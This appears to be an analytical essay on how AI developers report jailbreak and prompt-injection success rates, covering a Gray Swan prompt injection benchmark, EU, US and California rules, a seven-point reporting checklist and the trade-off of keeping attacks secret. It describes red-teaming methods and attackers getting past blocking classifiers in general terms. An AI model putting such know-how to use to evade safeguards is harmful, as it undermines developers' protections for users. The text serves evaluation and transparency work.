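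The two institutes also helped Gray Swan and several developers build a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan's public competitions. According to Anthropic's card, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing those that transferred well between models. Models used in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not used in them.

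Leaving out those models makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the benchmark only measures resistance to strong attacks developed on other models. An attacker who works directly on the target would probably do better. The tested models may also have had different safeguards. Gray Swan tested Claude models with their standard classifiers but without special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that other companies' models were tested as the public gets them, with or without extra safeguards.

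### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or list the attacks that developers must try.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, gives more detail about elicitation strength. Developers who sign it agree that their evaluators should match the abilities that misusers could realistically have, and agree to consider how people might get around their safeguards. This standard is sensible because it ties the strength of the test to a particular attacker. But the developer still decides, at least at first, how skilled and well funded that attacker is. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may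 publish shortened versions, so the regulator can see more than the public.

In the United States, NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends red-teaming, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum attack strength. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may remove details for security reasons, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as security allows, explain what kind of information they removed and why. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

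A developer could meet all of these requirements and still publish a success rate that readers can't interpret.

### What a report needs to state

The gaps in these documents suggest a short list of what readers need in order to interpret an ASR:

1. The exact target, including its system prompt, its filters and any model that takes over when a filter blocks a request. The prompt injection benchmark leaves this unclear for Anthropic's competitors. The tester's account can matter too, because OpenAI treats accounts it considers risky more cautiously.
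2. The number of goals and how the tester chose them. The 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs could be 100 attempts at each of 67 goals or two attempts at each of 3,350.
3. The types of attack, with a separate result for each, and whether the developer had trained the model on them. "Automated and manual" could describe almost any set of attacks.
4. The number of attempts per goal, and how many goals gave way at least once. The malicious coding test lacks the second of these.
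5. What the attacker could see and change between attempts. Anthropic states this for its own hacking test but not for Gray Swan's chat questions.
6. The rule for success, who or what applied it, and how often that judge is wrong. Anthropic doesn't say who or what decided whether its model had refused a malicious coding request.
7. How often the same target, with the same safeguards, refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's 0% comes from a different configuration from the one that outside testers attacked.

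Most of this information would fit in one table per test. Measuring the judge's error rate takes the most work, because people have to label a sample of responses from that particular test.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, since others can copy them, as the reruns of attacks from the 2025 agent competition showed. Even a general description can be risky if the developer hasn't fixed the weakness, because an experienced attacker may work out the details.

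This reason doesn't apply to most of the list, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of goals, the attempts per goal or the judge's error rate. Results for each type of attack are more sensitive, because they suggest which attacks to try first. But the work of Shukla and colleagues on choosing between published jailbreaks suggests that even a non-expert could learn this from the model's responses with fairly little effort. If the results reveal a serious weakness, the developer can delay publishing them until it has a fix.

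Outsiders have already published this kind of detail about Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives the number of goals (7,826, in ten categories of harm), the judging rule and a separate success rate for each family of attack. Franco also used the same panel of judges for all three models. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs sessions is another good example, because it gives enough detail for readers to disagree with the final count without including any prompts.

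Outside checks matter most when a developer chooses the attacks and benefits from a low score. A company can publish an accurate figure that covers very little. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new classifier blocked the technique that had led to the export controls "in over 99% of cases". That is useful evidence that Anthropic had dealt with one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others. Even with the known technique, an attacker who kept trying might eventually succeed.

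Developers can let a trusted outsider see the attacks without publishing them, as MLCommons does. Anthropic names the companies that tested Fable 5.1 and summarises what they found, which is much better than an anonymous assurance. However, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs itself, and they may want more work from it. Anthropic also says that external evaluators must now keep its blocking classifiers on. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that can write working exploits, but outsiders will find it harder to tell how well the model would resist an attacker who got past the classifiers.
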